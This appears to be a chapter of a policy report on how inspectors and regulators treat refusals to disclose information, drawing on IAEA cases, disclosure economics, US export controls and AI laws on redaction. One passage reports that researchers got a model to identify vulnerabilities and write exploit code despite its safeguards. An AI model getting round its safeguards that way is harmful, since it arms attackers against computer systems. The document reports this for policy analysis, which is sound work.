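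Officials can punish a refusal as a breach of the rules without drawing an adverse inference about what the party was hiding. They do this when a buyer of controlled goods blocks an end-use check. The IAEA's governing board made this distinction when North Korea refused an inspection in 1993.

### North Korea's two sites

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over, and the two should have matched if they came from the same fuel. By July the results were inconsistent with each other and with North Korea's account. North Korea might have separated more plutonium than it had declared.

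The IAEA wanted to examine places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre where it thought North Korea kept waste. On 14 September 1992 its officials saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, and they later learned that it had another level below ground. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency asked to return and take samples, and told North Korea it was interested only in the space under the floor. It also asked to visit a second site, across the road from a waste store that inspectors had already seen.

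North Korea refused both visits in January 1993, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party, meaning American intelligence. This objection had some merit, since a hostile state could invent evidence to get inspectors into a rival's military bases. But the IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore what it had been told about the two sites.

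The IAEA's head, Hans Blix, formally requested access on 9 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. Blix wrote a week later that calling the sites military "in no way immunizes them from inspection". He offered, however, to discuss arrangements that would reduce North Korea's security concerns, provided that inspectors could still do their work and take samples. North Korea had given a very general reason for its refusal. It had supplied some further information but had not satisfactorily explained the samples, and it did not take up Blix's offer.

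On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea "in non-compliance with its obligations" because it had denied inspectors access that its safeguards agreement required. The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. It did not claim that North Korea had diverted plutonium, although the IAEA had warned that there might be grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

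An AI regulator could use the same approach against a developer that refuses to produce its training records, finding it in breach without claiming to know what they contain. But such a finding does not give inspectors access. After the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, inspectors still did not get into the two sites, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

### Iraq's missing weapons

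Iraq had a heavier burden. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, then give them up for destruction under international supervision. Iraq had to show that it had disarmed, and economic sanctions continued in the meantime.

Iraq damaged its own case that summer by secretly destroying many of the weapons with no inspectors present. It later said it had few records of the destruction. Until July 1995 it also denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme, and it admitted only in August, after a senior official defected, that it had filled bombs and missiles with biological agents. Inspectors therefore had good reason to ask for evidence beyond Iraq's own statements.

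The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002 as part of a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, led by Blix. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The other 6,500 bombs would have contained about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. On 14 February 2003 Blix told the Security Council, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that he could not exclude the possibility. He said Iraq should hand over any banned weapons it had or present credible evidence that it had none.

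Iraq was trying to do so by then. It dug up bombs and fragments at a place where it said it had destroyed them in 1991, and it proposed to measure traces of anthrax in the soil where it had dumped its stock. In March, Blix replied that the excavation might at best establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there. Iraq would still have to show how many it had made, and without production records, excavation could not account for them all.

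The American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush listed quantities of anthrax, nerve agent and other material that Iraq had failed to account for, and said repeatedly that Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them. The two governments had other grounds, including reports from defectors and intercepted conversations, but much of this evidence was wrong or had been misread. They invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for the American government, reported in 2004 that it had found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

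It was reasonable to require Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, because Iraq had built the weapons, lied about them and knew more about them than anyone else. But its failure to prove this showed only that the question was still open. A state that has burned its records looks the same to inspectors whether it is hiding weapons or has none. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons, which gave him a reason to be ambiguous even if he had none.

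Many records of AI training are temporary. A developer that deletes its logs after a few months to save storage could later be unable to answer an accusation, even if it is innocent. A duty to preserve records therefore protects the inspected party as well as the inspector.

### The building at Dair Alzour

IAEA inspectors reached a conclusion about what Syria was hiding even though Syria did not cooperate. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency's head told its Board on 2 June 2008 about allegations that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited once, later that month, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

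The inspectors found a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria said they came from the Israeli munitions. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Syria then refused to discuss the site in substance and ignored repeated requests for more information. The IAEA continued with the evidence it had, including satellite images, the layout of the destroyed building and the capacity of the pumps that could have supplied it with cooling water.

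The agency's May 2011 report concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, called this its "best assessment" (UN News, *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says*, 2011). On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance. Its resolution (IAEA, 2011) noted both the "loss of information" and Syria's lack of cooperation, but did not base the conclusion about the reactor on either.

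The agency had also asked about three other locations in Syria. It had much less evidence about them and said it could not assess what they were or whether they had been in operation. IAEA (2012) repeated this the following year. The agency drew a conclusion only about the location where uranium and photographs both supported it. If it had treated refusal as proof, it would have found against Syria on all four.

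The overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in 2024 gave outsiders an unusual chance to check that conclusion. The new government let the IAEA into Dair Alzour in August 2026, and Syrian and agency experts began removing the reactor's remains from under reinforced concrete, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). The agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in the country, mostly in fuel rods. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA said it was now "able to establish" that the old government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the Board declared Syria no longer in non-compliance on 9 September.

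The 2011 finding was therefore sound, but proving it took fifteen years and required a change of government. The proof also depended on physical evidence that is hard to remove completely, such as uranium dust in the soil. A developer that erased an illegal model might leave much less evidence.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets, where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and can choose what to reveal. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) argued that a seller who can disclose the truth freely and verifiably will usually do so, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who doesn't.

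Suppose ten AI developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. Outsiders know the range of scores but not which developer has which. If all ten say nothing, outsiders assume that each has the average score, 5.5. The developers with scores of 6 to 10 would do better by disclosing, so they do. Outsiders now know that the silent developers have scores of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with 4 and 5 disclose as well. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 discloses, and then the developer with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

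Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) how this process can stop early. In his model, investors are not sure whether a manager has any information to disclose, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Suppose the example also included ten developers with the same spread of safety who have never run the test. They would have to stay silent, and developers with scores of 1 to 4 could hide among them. The fourteen silent developers would have an average score of about 4.6, so disclosing would still help a developer with a 5 but not one with a 4. Silence would lower a developer's reputation from 5.5 to 4.6, rather than to 1 as in the original example.

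The arithmetic is the same if the ten additional developers have scores but a law or contract forbids them to release any. Robert Verrecchia had reached a related result in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) for cases where a firm can disclose but doing so is costly, for example because it would help competitors. The firm then discloses only if its news is good enough to be worth the cost.

Both replies apply to AI inspections, where disclosure usually has drawbacks. A developer may withhold a test transcript because it shows a violation, because it would teach someone to make a pathogen, or because the developer never kept one. Iraq in 2003 resembled Dye's manager who has nothing to show. North Korea could plausibly claim that disclosure would harm it, since its sites were under military control, but Blix's offer to reduce that harm made the claim less convincing. If an inspector offers a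 safe way to look and the party still refuses, the need for secrecy is a weaker explanation for the refusal.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Probability theory can express how much a refusal should change an inspector's mind. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often either compliant or cheating AI developers withhold information.

Suppose that 5% of inspected parties are violating a rule. When inspectors ask for a certain record, 90% of violators withhold it, and so do 30% of compliant parties, who have honest secrets to protect. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a party which withholds (W) is a violator (V), where C means compliant:

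P(V | W) = P(W | V) × P(V) / [P(W | V) × P(V) + P(W | C) × P(C)]

= (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.330 = 13.6%

The refusal nearly triples the probability of a violation, but more than 86% of the parties that refuse are innocent. The refusal would therefore justify another inspection, but not shutting a company down.

The inspectors could then ask for substitute evidence. Suppose they use a test that 95% of compliant parties and 30% of violators pass. For a party that withholds the record and passes the test, the probability of a violation falls to 4.7%, slightly below its initial value. The table shows the same calculation for 20,000 imaginary parties.

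| Group | Compliant parties | Violators | Share who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone inspected | 19,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Withhold, when 30% of compliant parties do | 5,700 | 900 | 13.6% |
| Withhold, then pass the substitute test | 5,415 | 270 | 4.7% |
| Withhold, then fail the substitute test | 285 | 630 | 69% |
| Withhold, when 90% of compliant parties do | 17,100 | 900 | 5% |

An honest developer with a real secret can therefore remove almost all the suspicion its refusal creates, if the substitute is good. If 80% of violators could pass the test, the probability would fall only to 11.7%. The calculation also assumes that violators who withhold the record are no better at passing the test than violators in general. That may be too generous, since a party that plans its refusals carefully may also prepare for the substitute.

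In the bottom row of the table, compliant parties withhold as often as violators do, so inspectors learn nothing from a refusal. Blanket claims of secrecy create this problem. If every AI company refuses to show its training records as a matter of policy, no one can fairly hold the refusal against any of them. Each company may have a sensible reason for the policy, but the shared refusal still protects any violator among them.

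Inspectors can change these numbers by making it easier for compliant parties to cooperate. Suppose they offer to read the records on the company's premises, take no copies and ignore anything unrelated to the rule. If only 5% of compliant parties still refuse, compared with 90% of violators, the probability that a refusing party is a violator rises to about 49%. Demanding a specific reason for each omission should have a similar effect, because a company that has to defend its omissions will probably withhold less. Violators will learn to give good reasons too, so the gain may be smaller than in this example.

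The starting probability of a violation matters just as much. If other evidence has already put it at 50%, a refusal by a party in the original example raises it to 75%. The inspectors in North Korea and Syria were in roughly this position, because they had samples that did not fit the official account. A regulator with no evidence beyond the refusal is closer to the 13.6%. If the whole industry refuses, the regulator learns nothing from the refusals and will need a substitute test.

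## How do export controls treat information about models and chips?

Export controls require companies to obtain a licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also escorts chemical weapons inspectors, licenses civilian products with military uses. A company applying to sell advanced AI chips has to tell BIS what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. It is in a weaker position to refuse than a company that doesn't need a licence, which loses little by refusing a regulator's questions if all its competitors refuse too. BIS must keep the answers confidential, and it can send officials to check them. But export controls can also obstruct an inspection, because letting a foreign inspector read an American company's code may count as an export.

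### What happens to the information companies file

The confidentiality rule is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h). It covers information that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements and investigations, as well as BIS's licensing decisions and any information it obtains or supplies under a treaty. Officials must withhold all this from the public, even under a Freedom of Information Act request, unless the Commerce Secretary determines that release is in the national interest, a decision the company cannot veto.

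The rule gives companies much less protection from the rest of the government. BIS must supply any filing requested by the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee. The committee may disclose confidential material only if its full membership decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office can also see filings, but may pass confidential ones only to Congress. Officials must share evidence of violations with other enforcement agencies and may share it with other departments case by case.

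An AI developer that filed its chip counts with the US Bureau of Industry and Security could expect the agency to keep them from competitors, but could not know how many officials would read them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has stricter rules, which require it to name the employee to the state 30 days before giving that employee access to the state's confidential information.

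Section 4819 of the same law forbids false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department and the concealment of any material fact, so a company's incomplete answer can be as serious as a lie. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require proof of wilfulness. The 2018 law set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and the $300,000 figure has since risen with inflation. BIS can also bar the offender from exporting.

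If a company will not answer, BIS can subpoena its records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Witnesses cannot refuse to comply on grounds of self-incrimination, but they can claim immunity.

### The 2024 plan for regular reports

In September 2024, BIS proposed to collect information directly from AI developers, whether or not they exported anything. It relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the military. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explains that this law lets the president demand reports and inspect a company's records and premises. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to gather information on powerful AI models. BIS sent developers a compulsory survey in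 January 2024, and the proposal would have made such reporting routine.

The text of the proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), set two thresholds. A developer would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. So would anyone acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster at the limit would take about a month to reach the training threshold:

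10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The imaginary company in the earlier example would not have had to report its 16,000 chips or its training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

After receiving a notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have had to describe its current and planned training, who owned and possessed the model weights, how it protected them, and what its testers found when they tried to make the model do dangerous things. The preamble mentions tests of whether a model could copy itself or help people without state backing make biological weapons. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it.

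These answers would have been very useful to a thief because they would have described the defences around every leading American model. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Companies were to send their quarterly notifications by email, a poor choice for documents that could reveal training plans six months ahead.

BIS promised to protect every submission under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. In 2024, that section barred officials from disclosing confidential information unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully broke the rule could go to prison for a year. That penalty might deter a careless or disloyal employee, but it would do little to stop foreign hackers.

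The proposal was also weak as a safety measure because it relied on the companies' own accounts. BIS might have used its power to inspect premises to check those accounts, but the draft rule did not provide for routine inspections. BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect the reports. The power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so a later president could revive the plan as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

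### The price of blocking a check

Section 4820 authorises BIS to inspect a buyer before granting a licence and to verify a shipment after it arrives. In these end-use checks, an official might visit a data centre in another country to see whether the chips are there and whether the owner is using them as it declared. BIS cannot force entry to a foreign building, so in practice it needs the host government's cooperation. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits.

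If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is reliable, it can put the buyer on the Unverified List. Exporters then need a licence for some sales that would otherwise qualify for an exception. Before selling the buyer goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement from the buyer describing the intended use and agreeing to cooperate with checks. BIS does not allege diversion by listing a buyer, just as the IAEA did not allege it in its finding against North Korea.

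On 7 October 2022, BIS announced a timetable for cases where a host government prevents a check. If the check has not happened 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If the government still prevents the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS begins moving the buyer to the Entity List. The Entity List is much harsher because exporters need a licence to sell the buyer most or all American goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

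BIS first applied the policy that December. China's commerce ministry had started to allow more checks, and BIS took about 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after checking them. It moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because it still could not check them. The threat probably worked better on China because Chinese companies had a lot of American trade to lose, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine.

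This policy can penalize a buyer for its government's refusal, even if the buyer would have let the officials in. The refusal also gives BIS little evidence about the buyer, since the government may have blocked every check in the country for political reasons. The policy makes more sense as a way to put pressure on governments than to identify buyers who break the rules. A similar rule could give foreign data centres a strong reason to admit AI inspectors, as long as they still needed American chips.

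It is unclear whether BIS still keeps to the timetable. The threat looks weaker than it did in 2022. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that, by one count, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the time, BIS was asking Congress to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. As introduced, it would also require licence holders to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promptly if they learn that a chip has moved to an undeclared place or user, or that someone has tampered with it. The bill would entitle only BIS to these reports, so an international inspectorate would have to ask the American government for them.

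### When showing something counts as exporting it

A deemed export is any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, according to the regulation quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. American law treats the release as an export to the country where the foreign person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, a company that shows controlled designs to an Iranian engineer in Texas is treated as having exported them to Iran.

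The status of model weights under these rules is unclear. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats it as rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule is still on the books, officials could start enforcing it much faster than they could write a new one.

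Suppose a French engineer from an imaginary international AI inspectorate visits a laboratory in California. She asks to read the unpublished source code the developer used to train its latest model, because she suspects the training rewarded deception.

The company's lawyers would first check the French citizen's immigration status. If she has a green card, she is a permanent resident, and showing her the code is not a deemed export. If she is on a visitor's visa, the lawyers must find out whether the code is on the control list. Published code is generally exempt, but this code is secret. Ordinary training code may still not be on the list, in which case the company could probably show it to her without a licence. That could change if the code included something that BIS controls separately, or if BIS had sent the company a special order.

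Suppose the code does need a licence for France. The engineer may still walk through the office, because BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Reading the code closely would be a release, and so would a detailed explanation from an employee. The company could let her run a compiled program, since the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. But this would be of limited help, because much AI training code is in Python, which developers usually run directly from the source. An American colleague could read the code for her, but would have to be careful about how much of it to describe.

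Otherwise, the company needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications, and the process can take up to 90 days. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 108 hours, so an AI treaty with similar deadlines could not rely on ordinary licensing. The engineer would face the problem again when she returned to her headquarters, because explaining the code to a Chinese colleague there could count as another export.

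American export law already makes an exception for chemical weapons inspectors. Licence exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the export regulations, covers controlled technology that inspectors see or hear about at an inspection site. It also lets them use abroad the knowledge they gained in the United States. It does not let them take samples collected in the United States out of the country, in line with the Senate's condition on ratification, and it applies only if the confidentiality of business information is "strictly protected". GOV also covers items the IAEA needs for official safeguards work.

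The exception names these organisations, so a new AI inspectorate would not qualify unless the government amended the exception. The amended version would have to restrict both what AI inspectors carry home and how they later use what they remember, since a training technique is easy to memorise.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

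On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

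Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (section 4817(b)(1)). The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia (section 744.22(b)). Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, because the models can reportedly attack computers, but called a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

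The order also assumed that using a model over the internet amounts to exporting it. A remote user receives the model's answers but never sees its weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

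The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, which skilled programmers can sometimes turn back into source code but which the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies are distilling its models. Still, the government's argument is much stronger for people who can handle the weights than for people who can only ask questions. No court settled the question. A software company with developers in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

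Outsiders also had little chance to judge the evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later tested several less capable models and said that all of them could produce the same exploit, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government had made its own assessment. He also said that, unlike a licence application, an "is informed" letter did not need review by other departments.

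De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export officials have long published technical thresholds, such as the strength of encryption that requires a licence, while classifying their methods of assessment. An AI regulator could likewise name the abilities that trigger a restriction but keep the test questions secret, so that companies would know when the rule applied to them and attackers would learn little.

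The government eased the order in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick had first restricted access by nationality, but in the end he relied on whether the government trusted the employer. A Canadian engineer, for example, could use the model only while working for an approved organisation or for Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

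Lutnick lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models came back the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also said it would tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards and share the new safeguards built in response. Information about these weaknesses and safeguards is some of the most capability-sensitive a developer has. Section 4820(h) might not protect all of it, because it covers what officials obtain under export-control law, and Anthropic described its commitments as voluntary.

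The order could have stopped foreign evaluators as well as customers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. From 12 June, however, any of its staff who counted as foreign persons would have needed an American licence to use the model again. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. A developer that wants foreign inspectors to test a powerful model would therefore be wise to get the government's written agreement first, even if the inspectors will never see the weights.

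## What do AI laws say about redaction, confidentiality and refusal?

The order against Anthropic's models relied on general export-control law. Laws written for AI developers are usually clearer about what a developer must disclose and what it may withhold. They differ most on who can read the unredacted text. In the European Union, a regulator can demand it. California lets the developer keep it in its own files, and starting in 2028, Illinois will require the developer to show it to an auditor.

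Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Before publishing its report, the developer blacks out a paragraph describing the questions that drew the most dangerous answers. An attacker could use that paragraph, but it might also show that the testers tested for only one afternoon, which the developer would want to hide.

### What the European Commission may demand

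The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does so. The model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would face these duties in Europe but fall below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand the technical documentation that a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) must keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation covers the model's architecture, parameter count, training methods, training data and training compute, which is most of what a competitor would want to know. In its request, the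 Commission must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but the Commission could argue that this phrase covers them. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, where the provider could suggest a safer arrangement, such as letting experts read the code on company premises.

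A provider cannot refuse a Commission request because the information is a trade secret. Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion leaves less for a thief to steal, but it could also leave a later investigator without evidence if the provider has not kept its own copy. Providers could probably withhold correspondence with independent lawyers, as the EU's courts allow companies to do in competition cases.

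Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or denies access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

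The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests or the answers, so outsiders may not learn what it asked for unless a company complains or a case reaches court.

The public sees much less than the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office their full framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model, with the reports redacted only where national security law requires it. Under Measure 10.2, they also agree to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the companies' safeguards.

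The imaginary developer could therefore leave its paragraph out of the published summary, but the AI Office could still read it. The Code does not require the developer to mark or explain the omission, so readers may not know there is anything to object to. A member of the public can ask the Commission for documents it holds and go to court if it refuses. The Commission may withhold information whose disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

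### Redactions that only the developer can check

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years (section 22757.12(f)).

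The imaginary developer might write that it had removed some test questions because they could help someone make a pathogen. A reader could judge whether this reason was plausible but couldn't check whether it was true. SB 53 does not give any official a routine right to read the missing text, or give readers a procedure for contesting a redaction.

Only California's attorney general could sue the developer for publishing a document that did not comply with the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The attorney general would first need some reason to suspect the redaction, and would then presumably ask the court to order the developer to produce the original. By contrast, when a federal agency withholds records under the Freedom of Information Act, the person who requested them can sue, and the agency may have to justify each omission to a judge.

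A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by writing less. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. If the imaginary developer leaves the test questions out of its summary, it hasn't redacted anything and has nothing to justify. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so hiding a failed test could still be illegal. But the developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

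California officials receive some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public receives an annual account that does not name the companies.

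Employees may be the most practical check on dishonest redactions. SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts or threats to stop certain safety staff from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them knows that a blacked-out paragraph describes careless testing, they could report it. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

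New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same permitted reasons for redaction, a duty to explain redactions where possible, and the same five-year retention period. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

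An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety plan and receive it with only the redactions that federal law required, according to PolicyRisk. The state appears to have removed that right when it rewrote the act in 2026. The final act also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This leaves New York with fewer ways than California to discover a bad redaction.

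### An auditor who can read the missing text

Illinois will let an outside auditor see what an AI developer has redacted. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

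The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as sent to the governor, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. The IAEA accepts a similar arrangement for sensitive drawings of nuclear plants.

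The auditor must check compliance with all of section 10, including the rule that redactions be necessary for one of the permitted reasons. An auditor who read the imaginary developer's redacted paragraph and found nothing dangerous in it could report the redaction as a violation. SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a similar opportunity.

The weakness is that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted version of the audit report, even if they ask for access to it. The auditor gives the report to the developer, who has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The developer sends the same redacted copy to both offices.

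A developer could therefore try to redact the auditor's finding that its redactions were excessive. Developers may not redact a finding because it is embarrassing, but officials would have no original to compare with the published copy. In chemical weapons inspections, the inspectorate's staff decide which of the host's proposed redactions to accept. Illinois could have given its auditors the same power, or at least let them send a list of unjustified redactions directly to the attorney general.

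SB 315 exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests. Its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute starts late.

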